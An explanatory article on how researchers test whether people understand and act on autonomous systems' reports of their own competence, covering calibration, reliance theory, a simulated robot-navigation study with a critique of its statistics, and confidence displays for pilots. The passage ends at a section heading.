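# Testing whether people understand and act on autonomous systems' reports of their own competence

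## What a competency report is and what testing it on people involves

A competency report is any statement or display by which an autonomous system tells its user how well it can do a task, is doing it, or has done it. These systems include robots, aircraft automation, image classifiers, and the large language models behind chatbots. A warehouse robot might report, before it moves, that it has a 70% chance of delivering a crate undamaged. A classifier, which is a program that sorts inputs into categories, might label a photograph of a mole "benign" and display a confidence of 83% beside the label. A language model repairing software might finish by reporting that two of the twelve tests still fail.

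Such reports matter because people have to decide which tasks to hand over to a machine and which to keep. They have a lifetime of practice at making this decision about other people, but Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, argue that the skill does not carry over to machines, which succeed and fail in distinctly non-human ways. Someone who watches a colleague do a hard task well can usually assume that the colleague will manage an easier one, but that assumption is unsafe with a robot. Designers hope that a competency report will help people judge what a machine can do, though whether it does depends on the people as much as on the software.

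### From the robot's self-assessment to the person's decision

Roboticists often use the term "proficiency self-assessment" for the computation behind a report. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-robot Teams* (Norton, Admoni and colleagues, 2022) defines proficiency by the chance that the robot will accomplish the task (and how fully), the time allowed, the range of conditions it may meet, and the standard that the job demands. A report of "70%" therefore needs a task, a deadline, a setting and a standard before anyone can check or use it.

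Their running example is a mobile robot that collects bolts and screws into a bin and carries the bin to a person who builds gearboxes. The exchange between the two has four stages:

1. The robot assesses itself. Its software computes low confidence that it can lift a bin full of screws.
2. The robot communicates. It turns the result into speech: "I am unlikely to pick up the bin without dropping it."
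3. The human understands, or partly understands. The worker hears the sentence, cannot see why the confidence is low, and asks.
4. The robot perceives the human. It registers the question and prepares a more detailed report, which returns the exchange to the communication stage.

Many systems have no fourth stage. For example, a percentage on a screen doesn't change when the user looks confused. Information can also be lost before it reaches the user. A robot may detect that something blocks its path but have no way to say which object it is, and a designer may replace a computed 34% with the word "low".

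Reports can be before-task, during-task or after-task, which Norton and colleagues call *a priori*, *in situ* and *post hoc*. Before the task, the user decides whether to give the machine the job. During it, they decide whether to step in, and afterwards, whether to accept the result and what to expect next time. A classifier's confidence fits this scheme a little awkwardly, because the program has finished computing but the user has yet to accept or reject its answer. For an experiment, the important thing is which decision the user still has to make.

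Norton and colleagues distinguish three kinds of human understanding, adapted from research on situation awareness, or how operators keep track of what is happening around them. Suppose the robot reports that it will probably fail to retrieve the large screw.

- *Perception* is receiving the message. The worker hears "large" and not "small". A researcher can test this by having her repeat the message, as pilots and air traffic controllers do.
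- *Comprehension* is extracting its meaning. A worker who knows only of small screws on the bench may apply the warning to the wrong object, although she heard every word.
- *Projection* is using the message to plan what comes next. The worker fetches the screw herself, or moves it to where the gripper can reach it.

In a narrower sense that suits experiments better, a user comprehends a report when her belief about the system's chance of success, or about its limits, matches what the report conveys. If the display shows 30% and she puts the robot's chances at 60%, she hasn't comprehended the report, even if she can recite the number.

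Researchers can measure all this explicitly, by stopping the task to ask questions, or implicitly, by watching what people do. Watching doesn't interrupt the work, but it requires an assumption about how beliefs lead to actions, which can be wrong. For example, a worker who fetches the screw herself may have understood the robot's warning, or may just be impatient.

### Why checking the algorithm is not enough

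Engineers can test much of a competency report without users. They mainly check calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success. If a system is well calibrated, 70% of the tasks it gives 70% confidence succeed. A common score for such predictions is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. A robot that predicts a 70% chance of success for each of ten deliveries and completes seven scores 0.21. If it had predicted 90% each time, with the same seven successes, it would have scored 0.25.

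Israelsen and colleagues point out that the Brier score measures how well a robot predicts its performance, not how well it performs. A robot that fails at most jobs will score very well if it predicts those failures accurately. And a robot that gives every job a 70% chance of success may be perfectly calibrated without helping its user decide which of the ten deliveries to take over.

Tests of competency reporting can leave out the people who read the reports, as a military research programme shows. In January 2019 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced its Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) programme. According to DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), the programme was to produce systems that continuously assess their own performance and communicate the result to human teammates "in an easily understood format". That goal involves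 both the machine's self-assessment and people's understanding of it, but the measures the programme's contractors used concerned only the machine.

*Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) describes work by a team at the defence company BAE Systems. The team generated 80,000 simulated road images in rain, snow, dusk and darkness, and trained a neural network on half of them to estimate the distance to obstacles for a simulated self-driving car. Other models then identified which conditions affected the network and predicted how it would perform in them.

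| Measure | What it asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the system identify the conditions that affect performance? | Over 95% |
| Correctness | How often does it predict the network's "strategy", meaning its broad pattern of internal activity? | 90% for a single strategy; 100% when it predicts the likely spread of strategies |
| Fidelity | How often do its estimates fall within the expected band of performance? | 80% as a high-level summary over a few combinations of conditions; 99% in full detail |
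| Reliability | How often does the network meet the requirements that an operator sets? | No score, only an example requirement: in sunshine, detect 99% of obstacles in time |

None of these measures tests whether users understand the reports. Coverage would still be over 95% if every operator misread every report. The fidelity row shows that the estimates were much more accurate in full detail than as a summary, but a person choosing a vehicle or watching a road will probably get the summary. The highest accuracy figure may therefore be for a report too detailed for anyone to read in time.

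DARPA's own illustration of the programme has a similar gap. A rider must choose between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car reports that it distinguishes people from objects with 90% accuracy in such conditions and has done so more than 1,000 times. The other reports 99% accuracy but fewer than 100 attempts. According to DARPA, the rider could use this information to make an informed decision.

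It is not obvious that the rider would. Suppose the 99% car got 98 of 99 judgements right. A standard 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy then reaches down to about 94.5%, while the interval for the 90% car runs from roughly 88% to 92%. On these numbers the 99% car is the better choice, provided that its past trials resemble tonight's drive. Some riders would surely see "more than 1,000 times" and choose the 90% car. Scores for coverage or fidelity can't be used to work out how many would, so somebody has to show people the two reports and see which car they choose. DARPA's *CAML* page now lists the programme as complete, and some researchers went on to run such tests, including a group at the University of Colorado that used a simulated delivery robot.

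### Understanding, action and results

A study with human participants can test separately whether people understood a report, whether they acted on it, and whether results improved. Papers often move between these questions with little notice, but a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the next.

The gearbox example shows that a person can understand a report and still act on it wrongly. The robot reports that it is unlikely to retrieve the large screw. The worker understands and believes this, and would correctly answer any quiz question about the robot's chances. She then stands the screw upright to make it easier to grasp. But the screw is too big for the gripper, so her help makes no difference and the robot fails. Norton and colleagues trace this kind of error to the person's model of *why* confidence is low, which a probability alone doesn't correct.

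People can also act sensibly on a report without getting better results. If a robot is so good that people would have given it every job anyway, even a flawless report won't change the outcome. A report also won't help if it arrives too late or takes longer to read than the job takes to do.

Good results also don't prove that people understood a report. Norton and colleagues allow that a person may miss part of a message and still change plans appropriately, and results can improve with no understanding at all. Suppose an AI adviser is right 90% of the time and its users are right 70% of the time on their own. A confident-looking display that persuades users to accept every answer will raise their accuracy to 90%, though they haven't learned to tell a strong answer from a weak one. The same display would lower their accuracy if the adviser were right less often than they are. A study that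 measures only results cannot distinguish this display from an informative one, which is a good reason to measure understanding and action too.

### When relying on the system is the right choice

To judge whether people act sensibly on a report, a researcher needs a standard for what sensible action would be. The usual one comes from decision theory. Let *p* be the system's chance of success, *V* the value of success, and *A* the value of the best alternative, such as doing the job oneself. If failure pays nothing, the person should rely on the system when

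*p* × *V* > *A*.

Suppose a delivery is worth $100 if it arrives and nothing if it does not, and sending a person is certain to yield $50 after wages. If the robot has a 60% chance of success, sending it is worth $60 on average, so the robot should go. At 40%, sending it is worth $40 on average, so the person should go. The two options are worth the same when the robot's chance of success is *A*/*V*, here $50/$100, or 50%.

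The required chance of success is higher when failure does damage. If a failed delivery costs $100, a 60% chance of success makes the robot worth only $20 on average (0.6 × $100 − 0.4 × $100), and it needs a 75% chance to match the $50 alternative.

This has two implications for study design. First, reports matter only near the threshold. With a switch point of 50%, a move from 60% to 70% should change nobody's choice, so a study in which every report is above 50% could not show whether people use reports well. Second, the rule depends on the true chance of success, but the user sees only the reported one. If deliveries reported at 60% succeed 45% of the time, a user who understands the report and follows the rule loses $5 per delivery compared with sending a person. The loss comes from the system's poor calibration, but a researcher who looked only at outcomes might blame the user.

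*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) applied the same reasoning to the choice between a human and a machine for detecting faults. Its criterion depends on how often each misses faults or raises false alarms, the consequences of right and wrong decisions, and how common faults are. Recent economic models extend it. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a user who knows the AI's expected error on each task should delegate exactly when using the AI is worth at least as much as the alternative. The model also includes a more cautious rule, under which the user assumes an error near the top of the plausible range, because organisations in high-stakes fields do not delegate on average expectations alone. Such caution makes experiments somewhat harder to interpret, because a participant who turns down a robot with a 60% chance of success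 may have misunderstood the report or may simply dislike risk.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models another option, in which a worker delegates a task and then puts some effort into catching the AI's errors. Suppose the worker succeeds 80% of the time alone and the AI succeeds 70% of the time. Delegating without checking lowers the success rate to 70%. If the worker catches half of the AI's errors and redoes those tasks with her usual 80% success, the rate becomes 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.5 × 0.80 = 82%, slightly better than working alone, before counting the effort of checking. So the right response to a middling confidence report may be to delegate the task and check the result carefully, but participants can't choose that in a study that offers only "accept" and "reject".

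### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Reliance means that the user leaves the task to the system or accepts its answer. Comparing the user's behavior with the rule above gives four possibilities.

| | The person relies on the system | The person does not rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| **The system is the better choice** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **The alternative is the better choice** | Over-reliance | Appropriate refusal |

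The general goal is appropriate reliance, which means relying on a machine when it can do the task and not relying on it when it can't. A report that frightens people away from a machine may well prevent over-reliance, but it will cause under-reliance, so a study that counts only one kind of error can make a bad report look good.

Many studies of AI advice instead fill in the table by whether the advice was right in each case. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), for example, counts a person as over-relying when they start with the correct answer, receive wrong advice and switch to it. It also notes that reliance cannot be inferred when the person's first answer matches the advice, since nobody can tell whether the advice had any influence.

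*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains that judging by outcomes can count a user as over-reliant even when she follows the best policy available to her. In the earlier example, the adviser is right 90 times in 100 and the user 70 times in 100. If she cannot tell which ten of the adviser's answers are wrong, her best policy is to accept all 100. An outcome count would still record over-reliance wherever she gave up a correct answer of her own for one of those ten. Researchers disagree about which count a study should use.

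Guo and colleagues also separate two failings that look the same to an observer. A person may hold wrong beliefs about how often the AI is correct, or may hold correct beliefs and fail to act on them. Publishing the AI's measured accuracy might correct a wrong belief, while someone who ignores a correct belief may need better incentives or a design that makes them stop and think. This distinction matches the one between understanding a report and acting on it.

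Their framework also helps explain discrimination, which is how well a person tells the cases where the system is right from those where it is wrong. Suppose two users each disagree with an AI 100 times and each give way 60 times, so they rely on it equally. One gives way in the 60 cases where the AI is most likely to be the better judge, and the other gives way more or less at random. The difference between their scores comes entirely from discrimination, and improving discrimination is arguably the main purpose of a case-by-case confidence report.

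Reliance is harder to measure with language models. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) observes that the few studies of reliance on these models had mostly asked people to judge statements true or false, which lets researchers record reliance as a yes or no. A user with a two-page answer can rely on only part of it, keeping one paragraph, rewriting the next and ignoring the rest.

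### The tools of a human study

Most of the experiments use a few methods. *Random assignment* means that chance decides which version of a report each participant sees. The groups are then similar on average in skill and caution, so a difference in their behaviour probably comes from the report. In a *between-subjects* study, each person sees one version, and researchers compare the groups. In a *within-subjects* study, each person sees several versions, and researchers compare each person's responses across them. This takes fewer participants, but what someone learns from one version can affect their response to the next, so researchers usually vary the order.

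A *control group* shows what would have happened without the report. The simplest control gets no report. A stricter control gets a random report that looks the same as the informed report, which the system computes from its real prospects. If people do equally well with both reports, any benefit came from seeing a report and not from the information in it.

*Incentive pay* ties participants' earnings to their decisions, for instance with a bonus for each successful delivery and a deduction for each loss. This gives participants a reason to think about their choices. It also sets *V* and *A* in the rule for reliance, so the researcher can work out which choice was better, at least for a participant who wants to maximise average earnings.

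Studies of advice commonly add a two-step procedure in which the participant answers alone, then sees the system's answer and may revise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance on AI advice, 20 of which used this procedure. It is popular because several measures of reliance require the participant's first answer.

Finally, questionnaires measure *self-reported trust*, the user's rating of a system, often given as agreement with statements about it on a numbered scale. This trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is a behaviour, and a user can easily have one without the other. A driver may distrust a navigation system but follow it anyway for lack of a map. A user may rate an adviser highly because it keeps agreeing with her, which, as Raees and Papangelis note, does not show that she relies on it appropriately.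 Higher trust is also not necessarily a good result. If a robot fails most of its deliveries and reports this, a successful report should lower users' trust ratings.

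## A robot that states its confidence before it sets off

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) of the Colorado group tested before-task reports with a simple computer game. They recruited 155 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and asked them to bring simulated robots safely across a map. Before some drives, the robot stated how confident it was of reaching the goal. The participant could then let it drive, drive it by hand or call off the mission, and earned a bonus that depended on the result.

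The experiment had a control group that saw random reports, a baseline with no reports, incentive pay and a behavioural measure of reliance, but the published analysis doesn't make full use of them.

### The map and the robots

The map was a grid of about 31 squares by 8. Participants could always see the robot and its goal, but the rest of the map was dark until the robot came near. The dark areas hid three kinds of hazard: obstacles, craters and debris. Obstacles blocked the way. Entering a crater ended the mission in failure, whether the participant or the robot was driving. Debris had an effect only when the robot drove itself. If it tried to enter a square with debris, it landed on a random open square next to that one. Debris was presumably dangerous because of nearby craters.

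Two buttons switched between manual and automatic control, and a third aborted the mission. Participants could switch as often as they liked, so they could leave the robot on automatic across open ground and change to manual when a crater came into view.

Chance decided two things about the robots that each participant met:

- *The report.* Some participants got informed reports, which the software computed from simulated drives on the map ahead. Others got random reports, which it drew with equal probability from the same five labels.
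- *The driving.* Good robots followed their route plan at every step. Degraded robots followed it half the time and otherwise moved in a random direction. Since one random move in four happens to be the planned one, a degraded robot made the planned move 62.5% of the time.

Nobody told participants which kind of robot they had. Everyone practised with a good one, so those who then got a degraded robot probably overestimated it at first.

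Each participant also did a set of drives with no report, in random order with the others. A set contained four drives. The analysis covers 1,237 drives, three short of the total for 155 participants doing eight each, so each person evidently did four drives with reports and four without.

### From 100 simulated drives to one word

The informed label came from the Factorized Machine Self-Confidence method. Hutchins and colleagues (2015) had proposed that human experts record in advance where a system's abilities would fail. In *Machine Self-Confidence in Autonomous Systems via Meta-Analysis of Decision Processes*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2019) wanted the system to compute these limits itself. They define self-confidence as a system's perceived ability to achieve its goals, after allowing for uncertainty about the world, its own state and its own reasoning.

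"Factorized" means that the method splits confidence into parts. In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, Israelsen and colleagues list five: the outcomes that the system expects, the quality of its planning algorithm, the validity of its model of the world, the match between its formal goals and the user's wishes, and its past experience. The grid-world robots used only the expected outcomes, a part called *outcome assessment*. It works as follows:

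1. A planning algorithm finds the best move from every square. It counts −1 for each move, +100 for reaching the goal and −100 for falling into a crater.
2. The software simulates 100 drives with this plan and records the total reward of each.
3. It compares these totals with a threshold for an acceptable result. In real use the user would choose the threshold, but in the experiment it was always 0.
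4. It weighs the results above the threshold against those below and turns the ratio into a score from −1 to +1.
5. It translates the score into "very bad", "bad", "fair", "good" or "very good".

The participant then read a sentence above the map, such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal."

The fourth step contains a mistake, at least as the 2022 preprint prints it. Let *U* be the part of the average reward that comes from drives above the threshold, and *D* the part that comes from drives below it. The printed formula is

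score = 2 / (1 + *e*^(*U*/*D*)) − 1.

With a threshold of 0, *U* is never negative and *D* is never positive, so their ratio is zero or negative and the score falls between 0 and 1. A robot certain to end up in a crater would score 0 and report "fair" confidence, and no robot could report "bad". Treating losses as positive numbers only moves the problem to the other half of the scale, where a robot certain to succeed would report "very bad" confidence.

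Participants with informed reports did see both good and bad labels, so the software must have computed something else. Israelsen and colleagues give a version that works. It measures how far each result lies above or below the threshold, counts shortfalls as positive numbers, and in its simplest form reduces to

score = (*U* − *D*) / (*U* + *D*),

where *U* is now the average gain above the threshold and *D* the average shortfall below it, each taken over all the drives. The score is +1 if every simulated drive beats the threshold, −1 if every drive falls short, and 0 if gains and shortfalls balance.

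On a map where a successful drive takes 30 moves and a failed one ends in a crater after 15, success is worth 100 − 30 = 70 and failure −100 − 15 = −115. If 80 of the 100 simulated drives succeed, *U* is 0.8 × 70 = 56 and *D* is 0.2 × 115 = 23. The score is (56 − 23)/(56 + 23), or about 0.42, so the robot reports "good" confidence. If only 40 succeed, *U* is 28 and *D* is 69, so the score is about −0.42 and the robot reports "bad" confidence.

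The same arithmetic gives the range of success rates behind each label on this map. Israelsen and colleagues also describe a simpler score that counts only how often the robot succeeds and ignores the size of gains and losses. The last column shows what the labels would mean under that score.

| Label | Score | Chance of success on the example map | Chance of success if the score ignores size |
|---|---|---|---|
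| Very bad | Below −0.75 | Below 19% | Below 12.5% |
| Bad | −0.75 to −0.25 | 19% to 50% | 12.5% to 37.5% |
| Fair | −0.25 to 0.25 | 50% to 73% | 37.5% to 62.5% |
| Good | 0.25 to 0.75 | 73% to 92% | 62.5% to 87.5% |
| Very good | Above 0.75 | Above 92% | Above 87.5% |

The instructions described "fair" as an equal chance of exceeding or falling short of the user's expectations. On the example map, a robot with a 50% chance of success is at the bottom of the "fair" band, because the penalty for a crater is larger than the reward for the goal. A participant who took the description literally would therefore have underestimated most "fair" robots.

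An estimate from a hundred simulated drives is also somewhat noisy. If the true chance of success is 73%, most batches will contain between 64 and 82 successes, so the participant may read "fair" or "good" depending on luck.

The degraded robots raise a more serious doubt. Conlon and colleagues write that the simulations followed the route plan, and they define degraded driving as a departure from that plan. They don't mention adding the random moves to the simulations. If the simulations left them out, a degraded robot's "informed" report was based on better driving than participants saw on the screen, and many participants in the informed group read overconfident labels.

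### What the pay scheme made worth doing

Participants began each drive with 5 points. They lost all 5 if the robot failed, 3 if they aborted, and 0.1 for every move they made by hand. The points determined a bonus on top of a base rate in line with the federal minimum wage.

If the robot drives the whole way and has a chance *p* of success, it earns 5*p* points on average. A manual drive of 30 moves loses 3 points, which leaves 2 of the 5 if the drive is certain to succeed. That is a reasonable assumption for a careful person, since debris did not disturb manual driving and craters appeared on the map as the robot approached. By the rule for reliance, automatic control is then the better choice when 5*p* is greater than 2, which means the robot's chance of success is above 40%.

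Aborting at once also earned 2 points, so a participant whose robot had no realistic chance of succeeding could get the same bonus by pressing the abort button once as by pressing the arrow buttons 30 times. Aborting was the better choice if the route was longer or if there was even a small risk of steering into a crater. With a 90% chance of success, for example, the 30-move manual drive was worth only 1.8 points on average.

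The best response to "fair" depended on the length of the route. If manual driving took 30 moves, it earned 2 points, and participants should have left the robot in control. Automatic control would earn an average of 2.5 points if "fair" meant a 50% chance of success, and most "fair" robots on the example map have a better chance than that. If manual driving took 20 moves, it earned 3 points, so the robot needed a chance of success above 60% to be the better choice, and "fair" covers robots both above and below 60%. Participants could see the goal and roughly judge the distance, but they couldn't tell from the label whether the robot's chance of success was nearer 50% or 73%.

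The label "bad" could also mislead participants. On the example map, it covers chances of success from 19% to 50%, but a robot with a 45% chance earns 2.25 points on average, slightly more than a 30-move manual drive. A participant who took the label at face value would have driven by hand and earned slightly less on average. The mismatch arises because the label depended on the robot's rewards, while the sensible decision depended on the participant's pay, and the two weighted failure differently. A percentage would have been easier to use here, at least for people comfortable with percentages.

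The best choice was often to mix automatic and manual control. Suppose the robot has a 60% chance of crossing the map alone, but ten manual moves past a group of craters would raise this to 90%. Full automatic control earns 3 points on average and a full manual drive earns 2, while the mixture gives a 90% chance of 4 points, or 3.6 on average. A participant who took over for part of a drive may therefore have been following an excellent strategy.

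### Fewer failures and more aborted missions

As one would expect, teams with good robots failed much less often than teams with degraded ones. Conlon and colleagues report a chi-square of 164 on 1,237 drives for this comparison. This statistic grows as the observed counts move away from what would be expected if the groups did not differ.

Informed reports had a smaller effect. Drives with an informed report failed significantly less often than drives with no report (χ² = 19.8, 904 drives, *p* < .0001). Participants also aborted more missions when the robot gave a report. Conlon and colleagues suggest that the report gave people a hint of how difficult the map was.

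Aborts rose as failures fell, which makes the fall in failures harder to interpret. Every drive ended in success, failure or an abort, so failures can fall because people succeed more often or because they give up more often. The chi-square test covered all three outcomes together, so its large value doesn't show which of them changed. Giving up saves 2 points when the robot would have failed, but loses 3 when it would have reached the goal. The average number of points per drive would show whether participants scored better overall, but the preprint doesn't report it.

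The printed effect size is also too large. Conlon and colleagues report 0.22 and call it moderate. The usual measure for this kind of table is Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1 and is the square root of chi-square divided by the number of drives. That gives √(19.8/904), or about 0.15, which is small by the usual convention. The same calculation for good against degraded robots gives 0.36, close to their printed 0.35, so the 0.22 looks like a mistake.

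The test also treats the 904 drives as independent, but each participant contributed several, and a careless person will tend to be careless in all of them. The evidence is therefore weaker than the *p*-value suggests, though the result would probably remain significant. If the 904 drives carried only as much information as 452 independent ones, chi-square would fall to about 10, which is still above the usual cut-off of 6. A proper correction needs each participant's records.

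The test also appears to compare the report drives of 71 people with the no-report drives of all 155 participants. Each participant did four drives without a report, which makes 620 and leaves 284 of the 904, or four each for 71 people. If a slightly larger share of the 71 happened to have good robots, they would have failed less often even if nobody read the reports. The design allowed a comparison of those 71 people's drives with and without reports, which would have removed this risk.

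The largest gap is that Conlon and colleagues left random reports, the stricter of the two controls, out of the significance test, though they plotted those results next to the others. Drives with informed reports went better than drives with none, but this doesn't establish that the information in the reports was responsible. Two of the five random labels are "bad" or "very bad", so even random reports will sometimes frighten people into aborting or driving by hand, and both prevent some failures.

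### How people shared control with the robot

To measure reliance, Conlon and colleagues counted moves. Their *control proportion* is

(robot moves − participant moves) / (robot moves + participant moves).

The score is +1 if the robot makes every move and −1 if the participant does. A drive with 24 robot moves and 6 manual ones scores (24 − 6)/30, or 0.6. This is better than a yes-or-no record of who was in control because it captures people who took over for part of the way.

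Participants did more of the driving after the labels "very bad" and "bad" than after "fair", "good" and "very good", and all of these differences were significant (*p* < .0001). The preprint reports no significant difference within either group of labels, for instance between "bad" and "very bad". Participants seem to have treated the five labels as two instructions, roughly "drive it yourself" and "let it drive". That is fairly sensible when the main decision has a single threshold, but it suggests that the five labels gave more detail than participants used.

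Participants treated "fair" as a favourable label, which was also the better choice under the pay scheme for a route of about 30 moves. But the "fair" label probably never came from a real assessment. The analysis of informed reports compares only four labels, and "fair" is missing from its list of differences. If no informed report was "fair", everyone who saw that word was in the random group. With 333 random drives and five equally likely labels, that would be about 67 drives, all with a label unrelated to the map. The experiment can show how people respond to "fair", but not whether that response was a good one.

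Conlon and colleagues observed that participants tended to follow reports whether or not they were accurate. This is arguably the study's most important finding, because it means that a bad report can do harm. Suppose a participant obeys random labels. If the robot has a 90% chance of success, she takes over or aborts in two drives out of five and earns 2 points in each instead of an average of 4.5, so she loses about 1 point per drive overall. If the robot has only a 20% chance, she leaves it in control in three drives out of five and earns an average of 1 point in each instead of the 2 she would get by taking over or aborting, so she loses about 0.6 points per drive overall.

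It was reasonable for participants to trust the reports. The instructions explained what each label meant and gave no hint that some reports might be random. Participants had only four drives to discover this, and they learned nothing from some of them, because someone who reads "very bad" and steers by hand never finds out whether the robot would have managed alone. People might learn to ignore a useless report in a longer experiment, but this one was too short to tell.

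The statistical support for the finding is also weaker than it could be, because the analysis of all five labels pools informed and random reports, and the informed ones could account for part of the pattern. The "fair" label gives some independent support, as it probably appeared only in the random group and people still treated it differently from "bad". The preprint doesn't include a separate analysis of the random group, which would be a more direct test.

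Participants still used automatic control on some drives labelled "bad" or "very bad", though much less often. Conlon and colleagues wonder whether this shows a bias towards automation. It may, but the pay scheme is a simpler explanation for some of these choices. Letting a "bad" robot drive was the better choice if its chance of success was above 40%, and on open ground it made sense even when the chance was lower. To tell bias from good strategy, a researcher would have to compare each decision with the robot's real chances on the stretch of map ahead.

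The study measured reliance and results, but it did not establish how participants understood the robot's confidence labels. Participants took a short quiz on the instructions, which probably covered the labels, but were not asked to estimate the robot's chance of success. A participant who took "good" to mean 95% and one who took it to mean 65% would both have left the robot in control.

### Trust ratings that hardly moved

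After each set of four drives, participants rated the robot's reliability and capability on a standard trust questionnaire. They rated good robots much higher than degraded ones, by about one standard deviation on each scale, so they could evidently tell good driving from bad.

Capability and reliability ratings were slightly higher with informed reports than without, but neither difference was significant (*p* = .06 and *p* = .25, respectively). In their abstract, Conlon and colleagues nevertheless describe "small increases in self-reported trust".

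Even the .06 is too low. The tests were one-tailed, so they could detect only a rise in trust, and tests that allowed for a fall as well would double both *p*-values. The number of ratings is also wrong. Two questionnaires per person give at most 310 ratings, but the comparison of good and degraded robots has about 1,150 degrees of freedom, which is normally close to the number of observations. Each questionnaire seems to have been counted four times, once for every drive in its set. This repetition roughly doubles the test statistic. Without it, the 1.55 for capability would be about 0.8, which is no evidence of a change. The difference between good and degraded robots is so large that it would still be clear after the same correction.

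Conlon and colleagues think the questionnaire may have been the wrong instrument, because its questions are about performance. They had assumed that people would count the quality of the robot's self-assessment as part of its performance, but participants may have judged only the driving. That is plausible, but testing whether informed reports *raise* trust is also a problem, because many of the robots were degraded and accurate reports should have lowered trust in them. Average ratings across good and degraded robots could stay flat even if the reports worked perfectly. It would be more useful to test whether informed reports widened the gap in ratings between good and degraded robots.

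### One experiment in two papers, and the study before it

The experiment appeared again in October 2022 at IROS, a major robotics conference, in *I’m Confident This Will End Poorly* by Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022). They claim better task performance, informed choices between manual and automatic control, and "increased trust", and conclude that the reports helped operators understand when to rely on the robot. A project page, *Evaluating the impacts of a priori robot competency assessments on human decision-making*, lists both papers under the same study of 155 people, so they count as one piece of evidence.

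The three accounts of the study describe trust differently. The preprint's abstract reports small increases, the conference abstract reports an increase, and the project page describes trust as "calibrated with the agent's capabilities". The preprint's questionnaire ratings don't support an increase in trust. "Calibrated" is closer to the evidence if trust means willingness to leave the robot in control, since people handed over more of the driving when the label was better. But they matched their behaviour to the label, which in the random group had no connection with the robot's capabilities.

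The same caution applies to the claim about understanding. Participants relied more on robots that expressed more confidence, but they would have done the same if they were simply obeying the sentence above the map.

Brett Israelsen ran an earlier experiment with human participants at Colorado for his 2019 dissertation. As Israelsen and colleagues describe this line of work, participants supervised a simulated delivery vehicle that had to cross a road network while evading a pursuer. Some participants saw self-confidence reports and others saw none. Conlon and colleagues cite the dissertation for "promising preliminary results", with improvements in both trust and performance.

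The grid-world study improved on this design by adding random reports and by varying the robot's quality so that trusting it was sometimes a mistake. Trust results differed somewhat between the two studies. Trust rose in the dissertation but hardly moved in the grid world, and the tasks were too different to say why. The gain in performance appeared in both studies, which is mildly encouraging, but both come from the same laboratory and use the same method of self-assessment.

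Both studies used simple simulated tasks, and the grid-world drives were short enough that one sentence at the start stayed true until the end. Conlon and colleagues warn that on longer or more complex missions a before-task report can become outdated, and a person relying on it may then push the robot beyond its limits. The group's later study, *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission*, had 21 people work with a live ground robot that could revise its prediction during the mission.

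## Pilots and drivers shown a system's confidence as it changes

In 2006, aviation researchers tested continually updated reports of a system's confidence with professional pilots, and driving researchers later applied the idea to cars that mostly drive themselves. In both settings, people may have only seconds to act on a report, and they have to look away from something else to read it.

### Advice about ice that is sometimes wrong

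Ice on an aircraft's wings or tail disturbs the airflow and can cause a stall, a sudden loss of lift. The pilot needs to know where the ice is, because wing and tailplane stalls require nearly opposite recoveries. If the wing stalls, the pilot usually lowers the nose and adds power. If the tailplane stalls, the nose drops by itself and the pilot has to pull it up. The wrong recovery makes the stall worse, and an aircraft approaching landing has little height in which to recover.

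*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, a 2001 experiment, compared how three groups of nine pilots handled icing, with each pilot flying 20 simulated approaches. One group had no aid, one had a display that described the icing condition, and one had a display that gave instructions. Both displays improved the handling of ice when the information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots with either display did worse than those with no aid, and those given instructions did worst.

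A pilot would therefore like to know which advice is likely to be wrong. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether showing pilots the aid's own confidence could help them identify that advice. Thirty instructor pilots, in two groups of 15, each flew 28 approaches in a simulator with a moving cabin. A neural network helped them detect and handle icing. One group knew only the network's overall reliability, and the other saw continually updated information about its confidence.

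Price's dissertation on confidence displays, *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems* (2012), gives the aid's overall reliability as 70%. The updated group saw the aid's confidence for the current trial and the previous four, so pilots could compare the current value with recent ones. The display resembled the confidence figure beside a classifier's answer, with a short history added.

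### Why an average is not enough

McGuirl and Sarter argue that a pilot who knows only a system's overall reliability cannot decide case by case whether to follow its advice.

Suppose the aid is right in 70 of 100 icing encounters. Its confidence is 95% in 50 of the encounters and 45% in the other 50, and both figures are well calibrated. A pilot who judges by the feel of the aircraft is right 60% of the time. If she knows only the aid's average accuracy, her best policy is to follow it every time, which gives 70 correct responses. If she sees its current confidence, she can follow it in the 50 high-confidence encounters and use her own judgement in the rest, which gives 47.5 + 30 = 77.5 correct responses on average.

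The gain depends on how good the pilot is:

| Pilot's own accuracy | Correct responses in 100, knowing only the average | Correct responses in 100, seeing current confidence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70 | 72.5 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 70 | 77.5 | 7.5 |
| 70% | 70 | 82.5 | 12.5 |
| 80% | 80 | 87.5 | 7.5 |
| 90% | 90 | 92.5 | 2.5 |

The display helps most when the pilot is about as accurate as the aid is on average, because the aid's average accuracy then gives the least guidance about which of the two to trust. As with the robot's reports, the display does not help if confidence always stays on one side of the switch point, which here is the pilot's own accuracy.

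The example also assumes that the pilot is equally accurate in both kinds of encounter, which is optimistic because cases that are hard for the network may be hard for her too. If her accuracy falls to 45% in the encounters where the aid has 45% confidence, she gains nothing by switching to her own judgement. The low figure could still give her a reason to watch closely whether the first response works.

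### Fewer stalls and more changes of mind

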